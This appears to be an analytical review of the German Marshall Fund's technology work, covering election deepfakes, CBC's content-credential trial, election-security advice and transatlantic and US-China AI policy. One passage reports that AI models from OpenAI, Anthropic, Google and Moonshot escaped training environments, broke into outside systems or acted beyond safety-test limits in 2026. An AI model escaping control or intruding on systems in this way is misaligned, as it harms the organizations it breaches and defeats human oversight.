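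Before the Philippine midterms, Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* reported that AI fakes were becoming more frequent and more deceptive but that cruder edits remained more common. An Alan Turing Institute analysis of elections in 2025 covers financial scams and attempts to lower turnout as well as more sophisticated disinformation. This evidence does not contradict Simon and Altay's judgment of 2024, since none of it measures votes. Their doubt that AI will upend future elections is harder to assess, because the fakes they studied were of lower quality than those now in use.

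### A photograph with credentials

Deepfakes also make it easier for liars to dismiss real images as fake, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend." *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) opens with an example from August 2024, when Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a crowd. Content credentials address this problem by letting publishers show where a genuine photograph came from.

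GMF's trial of image credentials began at ASD as one of two initiatives that shared $1 million from the Rockefeller Foundation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *GMF Launches Project to Pioneer Novel Technologies that Strengthen Democratic Resilience* (2024). On 2 May 2024, GMF held a training workshop in Mexico City with 15 organizations. For the Mexican election a month later, the Canadian broadcaster CBC signed photographs with a tool from Truepic in what the German Marshall Fund (2024) called "a limited test." The Mexican photo agency Obturador used Microsoft's tools. CBC also signed images of Canadian, Indian and US elections. GMF published the results online in January 2025 as The 2024 Elections Content Credentials Repository.

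The credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). One photograph that CBC signed with them has a file name containing the date 8 May 2024, during India's election, and the word "Gyanvapi," the name of a disputed mosque in Varanasi. Marcos Armstrong, CBC's specialist in this field, linked to the photograph in a presentation in *Building Trust in the AI Era* (Armstrong, 2025). The presentation also explains how photographs move through CBC.

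Some newer cameras can digitally sign a photograph as they take it, which gives the earliest and most reliable evidence of its origin. CBC has tested such cameras, but its normal process did not authenticate photographs when they were taken. Photographs from freelancers and wire services often arrive unsigned.

When a photograph enters CBC's digital archive, staff can manually add a digital signature. The software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the image changes. It combines the hash with information such as who is signing and what edits they have made, and signs both with CBC's private key. If an editor later crops the picture, the old hash no longer matches, so someone has to sign the new version. Adobe's editing programs can record such changes, but in CBC's tests they sometimes listed edits made with Adobe's AI tool, Firefly, as "Other edits".

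On CBC's website, a link in the caption or text takes the reader to a public checking site called Verify, which recomputes the hash, checks the signature and displays the information CBC attached. The link for the Gyanvapi photograph opens a signed copy stored on a separate server. The networks that deliver images to readers often strip out credentials, especially when they resize a picture, and storing a separate copy avoids this. But Verify then checks only the stored copy, so the reader has to compare it by eye with the picture in the article. People who see the same picture on social media don't get the link.

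A valid credential shows that the file hasn't changed since CBC signed it and that the attached information came from someone with CBC's key. If CBC signed the photograph only when it reached the archive, readers still have to trust CBC about everything that happened before. A signed photograph can still deceive readers if the event was staged or an editor wrote a misleading caption. A missing credential doesn't show whether an image is real, because most real photographs have none and a forger can remove the ones that ChatGPT attaches to the images it makes.

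The trial also fit poorly with GMF's own findings about deepfakes, because it covered still photographs and most of the instances in Spitting Images included fake audio. CBC plans to extend its work to video and sound eventually, but even that would have done little to help Šimečka. Listeners would not have expected a secretly recorded conversation to have a signature, so a missing one would not have made them suspicious.

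GMF described the trial as the first use of these tools in a "global elections context." That wording is vague, and *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions*, from the Electoral Integrity Project, describes election observers' own experiments. Microsoft and Truepic supplied the tools, and their executives praised the project in GMF's launch announcement. Microsoft was also a GMF donor in 2024. The trial is good evidence that newsrooms could sign election photographs with these products, but it doesn't show whether readers checked the credentials or trusted the photographs more because of them.

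### Adoption since the trial

In May 2024 Gorman said content authenticity tools needed to become "as common as driver's licenses." They are still far from that, although equipment is less of an obstacle than it was. Nikon, Fujifilm and Leica have built credentials into cameras. IBC's *Stamping Your Content* (2025) lists the year's developments, including the Samsung Galaxy S25 and Google Pixel 10 phones and a Sony camcorder, the first to support the standard for video.

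Newsrooms have moved more slowly. In September 2025, France Télévisions began signing its midday and evening news bulletins every day, becoming the first news provider in the world to sign its daily output routinely, according to IPTC, a news industry standards body. That month, Armstrong reported that much of CBC's signing was still manual and that credentials still broke on the way to the reader. CBC hopes to automate the work when it replaces its archive and publishing systems. It is also considering invisible watermarks and digital fingerprints, which could reconnect an image with its credentials after a website strips them.

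Wider use could also put some people at risk. The C2PA standard allows users to redact sensitive information, but the World Privacy Forum warns that products implementing the standard could override its privacy guidance. In Mexico, which is dangerous for journalists, a photographer may have good reason to hide a name or location.

### Democracy-affirming technologies

GMF Technology returned to Mexico City on 11 November 2024 for a one-day hackathon, also funded with Rockefeller money. About 40 people in eight teams designed AI tools and pitched them to judges, according to the German Marshall Fund's *2024 AI and Democracy Hackathon*. First prize went to OlympiaAI, which was meant to help people respond to online abuse and protect their reputations. Second went to IsItBot, which would give journalists credibility scores for online profiles, and third to SQ2, a fact-checking app.

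The judges were assessing the promise of these prototypes. IsItBot's score for how suspicious an account looks could easily mislabel a real person with unusual opinions, a problem ASD knew well from Hamilton 68.

GMF's May 2025 report, *Democratic by Design*, draws on both the hackathon and the credentials trial. It calls for more "democracy-affirming technologies," which it defines as technologies "intentionally designed to protect and promote democratic values." The Biden White House had launched a set of international challenges under that name in December 2021.

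The definition depends on the designer's intentions, which don't determine how a technology will be used. In GMF's own example, a hackathon team used facial recognition, which GMF says can serve autocratic ends, to search the internet for deepfakes of a user. The same search could help a stalker or a police force find pictures of someone who didn't want to be found. A better test would be who can use a tool, on whom, and with what safeguards.

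The report's five recommendations are more practical than its definition:

- Newsrooms, social media sites and other platforms should build existing tools into their products.
- Governments, companies, philanthropies and universities should fund research scholarships.
- Governments should work with technology providers and hackers to look for weaknesses in new tools.
- Philanthropies, policymakers and companies should pay for documentation, training and new uses.
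- Governments should issue guidance on how the tools can help cybersecurity and national security.

The first would help credentials the most, because CBC can't stop other companies' platforms from stripping them. The third also matters, because people who have learned to trust a mark of authenticity are easier to fool with a forged one.

### Advice for election officials

At the Repository's launch, Gorman argued that AI safety for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, also means "fortifying the environments they're used in." There is a good case for this, because one company's safeguards don't stop anyone from using another company's model, while a well-protected election office is harder to break into whichever model wrote the phishing email. But much of the work falls on newsrooms and local governments, which have far less money than the companies that build the models.

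ASD's handbook for election officials, which Gorman wrote in February 2024 with David Levine, who had run elections in Ada County, Idaho, is the most practical version of this approach. It covers deepfakes as well as less obvious threats. Someone could use AI to flood an election office with public records requests or to produce large amounts of material for harassing its staff. Gorman and Levine also describe "perception hacking," in which attackers falsely convince voters that they have hacked an election. They thought AI-enabled cyberattacks were unlikely to prevent voting or an accurate count in places with paper ballots, secure handling and proper audits.

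Much of their advice is ordinary good practice, such as using multifactor authentication, rehearsing for a crisis, and building relationships with local reporters before anything goes wrong. They urge offices to move their websites to .gov addresses because AI makes it easier to build a convincing fake site. Only a quarter of election websites had .gov addresses at the time. They also suggest keeping paper voter registration cards in good order. In 2020, after a ransomware attack reportedly disabled the signature database in Hall County, Georgia, staff could still check mail ballots against paper cards, though more slowly.

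This advice holds up better than many of the predictions about deepfakes in 2024, because most of it is worth following even if no deepfake appears. Its weak point is that it relies on outside help, as Gorman and Levine repeatedly refer officials to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, for training, funding and support. CISA has since cut some of its funding, as CDT (2025) noted while calling for more election security resources, so small offices may now have to do more of this work on their own.

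## Policy arguments on AI governance and competition

GMF's work on technology policy predates its interest in AI. Karen Kornbluh led GMF Digital, formally the Digital Innovation and Democracy Initiative, whose staff joined GMF Technology in 2024. According to the German Marshall Fund's *GMF Technology* page, the program's subjects in mid-2022 included algorithm auditing and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In July 2022, Kornbluh published items on a hearing about transparency in political advertising, a new American "digital doctrine," and the CHIPS+ bill to support American chipmaking.

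GMF Technology's papers on AI focus more on China and economic strength. They don't form a single program, and their recommendations sometimes conflict, most clearly on whether to treat China only as a rival to beat or also as a partner in preventing accidents. GMF says its publications give only their authors' views.

### Talking to China about AI safety

Dylan Welch, GMF Technology's China technology analyst, argued for talking to Beijing in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. It came out on 23 September 2026, the day before Xi Jinping's state dinner at the White House. Welch expected little from the summit. Recent talks had mostly produced frustration, and the United States and China had different priorities, politics and business models for AI. Donald Trump had also rejected calls to slow the development of the most advanced models.

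Welch thought talks were still worthwhile because of what AI models had done that summer. In July, a group of OpenAI models escaped their training environment and then broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organizations the same month. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of safety tests. The Kimi-K3 case especially supports Welch's argument because it shows that China has the same problem with its own models.

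Caution also had some support in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. The Trump administration had set up a review of new models before release, which Welch described as only nominally voluntary. He proposed only that the two governments start building channels now, so that they can coordinate more seriously when the risks become harder to ignore.

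The summit achieved little, as expected. The White House announced a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits, with a follow-up exchange in November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Animates Transatlantic Ties* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said, after an earlier summit in May, that the two countries would begin talks on AI.

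In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Prescott (2026) judged the summit much more harshly. Trump's team had announced the dialogue and a hotline beforehand, and the meeting added no details. The hotline might mean only that Bessent and China's vice premier would answer their phones in a crisis. Prescott wanted guardrails that keep AI systems under human control, and warned that people would remember the summit as a "fatal blunder" if a worse incident came before governments acted.

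The main weakness of Welch's proposal is that a phone line does nothing to stop a model from escaping, though it could limit the damage afterwards. If an American model broke into a Chinese government system, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was under attack, and a call could help even if neither country had regulated AI. But officials on both sides would have to know whom to call and what they could share, and the summit announced no procedure for this.

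Welch deserves little credit for the forecast itself, because two days earlier, in *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) had also predicted little agreement.

### Competing with China

GMF Technology ends its newsletters by saying it wants democracies to "win the strategic technology competition with autocrats." In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Reflecting that aim, the August edition of the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025) complained that the deals made national security goals look as if they were "for sale." The goal in this case was to keep a lead over China in the models that run on such chips.

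That month Bonnie Glaser discussed the rivalry with Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in GMF's podcast *The Race to AI Dominance*. The episode's premise was that the United States and China are racing to spread and apply AI as well as to invent it. The United States had the best models, but China was ahead in some areas of research and application. Daniels and Hanna Dohmen had just written a *Foreign Affairs* article about how China was using AI to gain influence and what the United States should do to keep its lead. Their focus on use helpfully corrects comparisons that rank only the best models, because a country can gain influence abroad with models that are cheap and good enough.

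Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the idea of an AI race altogether. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he says Americans feel they must move as fast as possible because they wrongly assume that China would keep going if they slowed down. If he is right, each side's fear of the other could be driving much of the danger. But even people who want to slow down find the assumption hard to give up. When Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September 2026, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, ABC News reported.

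Welch's advice and GMF Technology's wish to outcompete China are compatible up to a point, since Washington can refuse to sell advanced chips to China and still talk to Beijing. They would conflict if Beijing asked for chips in return for deeper cooperation on safety. In 2025, China called for a global AI cooperation organization while suggesting that chip export controls contributed to a "technological monopoly." People who think losing control of AI is the greater danger might accept looser export controls as part of a deal, but those who most fear Chinese dominance would not.

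### Joint outreach with Europe

GMF Technology's earlier papers focused more on the countries that China might win over. In *Global AI Governance*, Tréhu and Jorge Ricart (2024) argued that the United States and the EU should approach these countries together. They feared that other governments might otherwise adopt standards or use AI in ways that weakened protections for rights. Their paper drew on workshops that GMF held as part of the European Cyber Agora, a forum it runs with Microsoft and an EU-backed project.

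Tréhu and Jorge Ricart thought much of the groundwork already existed. The United States and the European Union each had technology agreements with Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They had also jointly funded secure internet connections in Costa Rica, Jamaica, Kenya and the Philippines, though without tying them to AI policy. Low- and lower-middle-income countries were already making plans too, and accounted for six of the twelve national AI strategies published or announced in 2023.

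The paper recommended sorting possible partners by how easy they would be to work with. India was an example of an easier partner, while Kenya was a possible "regional champion," harder to involve but able to bring in its neighbors. The paper called countries unlikely to cooperate deeply on any terms "the impossibles." It argued that the United States and Europe would need to offer practical benefits such as infrastructure, research and training to compete with China's offers, because talk of shared values would not be enough. It also called for closer work in international standards bodies and a larger role for human rights groups.

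The plan required Washington and Brussels to want roughly the same things, which was doubtful even then. The EU had passed a binding AI law, while the United States relied on an executive order that left much of the work to federal agencies. Tréhu and Jorge Ricart correctly warned that Trump's return would make agreement harder. In September 2026, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In April 2026, the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, said the administration saw allies mainly as "export destinations" rather than as partners with their own interests. It advised Europe to show Washington the value of cooperating on AI and China, a much narrower aim than joint outreach to the rest of the world.

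GMF Technology has since looked for smaller areas of agreement. In September 2025, Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein published "From Minerals to Memes," with 17 hypotheses about where the two sides could cooperate. The paper covers four parts of what they call the AI value chain: infrastructure, data, models and algorithms, and the integration of AI into other systems, according to the September edition of GMF's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025).

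Europe and the United States don't depend on each other equally. Under a 2025 trade agreement, Europe intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Giambertoni (2026), in the RAND study *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, calls European doubts about relying on the United States a legitimate response to this kind of imbalance. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* argues that the United States and China are not interchangeable risks, because their political and legal systems differ. It recommends that Europe and the United States manage their dependence on each other deliberately. The distinction between the United States and China is fair, but an ally can still use dependence as leverage. Washington has threatened tariffs to press the EU to change its technology laws.

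Shared public data may be an easier place to start. The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* recommends reviving parts of a 2023 EU-US agreement on research in areas such as health and extreme weather. For medical records, it suggests federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own patients' records and sends only the changes in the model to a central server. The server combines these changes and sends back an improved model, so the records never leave the hospital. The article acknowledges that attackers may still be able to identify people, for example by combining datasets, and that the EU and US have different standards for anonymity.

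The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* advises Europeans to avoid the term "AI safety" when working with Americans and to talk instead about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy. The Trump administration had dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, but it still required federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. California and New York had also passed similar laws making large AI developers more open about their safety practices.

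This is sensible advice for getting a meeting, but none of the suggested labels easily covers biased hiring systems, which the article counts among AI's current harms. Some of those systems penalized résumés containing the word "women."

David Bray made a broader case for technology partnerships in "A Tech Upgrade for Jamie Dimon's Plan," which the German Marshall Fund published in October 2026. He was responding to a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase, proposed a plan for reviving the West. Bray argued that Dimon had overlooked how technology could help countries work together on prosperity and defense, and he wanted the plan to center on "people-centered technology." He wrote that cheap phones, commercial satellites and AI give individuals and companies abilities that only governments used to have. But the same tools also empower criminals and hostile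 states, and Bray noted the growing risk of misused biotechnology. Spreading technology will therefore not strengthen the West by itself, because its effects depend largely on who can use it and under what limits.

### Countries between the giants

Jagtiani and Kausch (2024), in *The Dawn of Pivotal Powers in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it would be a mistake for Washington and Brussels to dictate the rules for AI. They use "pivotal powers" to mean countries, such as India and Saudi Arabia, that use an advantage in one part of AI to gain influence between the United States and China. India's main strengths are its data and skilled workers, while Saudi Arabia has energy and money, including a $100 billion fund for digital technologies. One index ranked India 10th in the world for AI capacity and Saudi Arabia 14th. Another ranked India 40th for government readiness because its infrastructure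 and innovation lagged behind its talent.

Jagtiani and Kausch want the United States and Europe to treat such countries as partners with their own interests and bring them into supply chains. They suggest making use of India's ambition to speak for developing countries. They also want the EU and the United States to coordinate limits on outbound investment so that American technology doesn't leak to China or Russia. These aims are hard to combine, because a country is unlikely to feel like an equal partner while Washington decides which chips it may buy, as it did in the Middle East.

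Jagtiani and Kausch also acknowledge that AI could strengthen authoritarian rule. Saudi Arabia has what they call a "dire human rights record," and Chinese surveillance systems are already widespread there. They call for policies and funding to counter the danger, and want the United States and Europe to consider the views of civil society in any collaboration. But listening to rights groups won't stop the Saudi government from misusing a system it has already bought. Strict conditions on how it may use the technology would offer more protection, though they would make the partnership less equal.

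### The Transatlantic Tech Exchange

GMF Technology also brings American and European lawmakers together through the Transatlantic Tech Exchange. From 8 to 12 December 2025, it took three US state lawmakers to Brussels and Paris: Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Utah, and two Democrats, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Michael Moore of Massachusetts. According to Project Liberty Institute's *PLI Fosters Transatlantic Policy Exchange on AI* (2025), the people they met included Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office; Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act; and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI.

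Project Liberty Institute supported the trip as part of a partnership with GMF and the German foundation Stiftung Mercator. The institute's founder, Frank McCourt, had announced the partnership at a GMF conference in June 2025, according to *PLI Partners with German Marshall Fund and Stiftung Mercator* (Project Liberty Institute, 2025). The institute campaigns for people to have more say and a larger stake in the data economy, so it had a policy interest in the subject.

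*Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, GMF Technology's account of the trip, found most agreement on protecting children and on "redlines," or unacceptable uses of AI such as social scoring. It recommended a regular dialogue between European and American lawmakers on these two subjects, with a shared database of what each government had tried. It also urged governments to use their buying power to set standards for AI and to hire more technical experts to advise legislators.

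The account argues that Europe lags in AI mainly because of divided capital markets, energy costs and limited access to computing power, rather than regulation. It points out that many provisions of the AI Act had not yet taken effect, but investors and companies can react to a law before it applies, which weakens that point. The trip was a poor test of how much agreement is possible, because all three American lawmakers already sat on a national task force on AI and cybersecurity and were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

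In May 2026, ten members of the European Parliament made a return visit to Washington, Virginia and Massachusetts, where they met officials and entrepreneurs and toured a data center. The German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* reported that each American party was divided over AI. For example, the White House wanted companies to innovate freely, while a group led by the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon wanted the government to test and approve potentially dangerous models before deployment. GMF Technology promised more articles and a final report.

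GMF and the Project Liberty Institute describe the contacts and discussions that came out of these visits, but they don't name any law or policy that changed as a result. There is also no good evidence that the policy papers influenced governments. The closest is a resemblance GMF Technology noted in September 2025 between its "tech stack" framework and the Trump administration's plan to export a "full-stack AI tech package." But "tech stack" is a common software term, and the resemblance doesn't show that officials got the idea from GMF.
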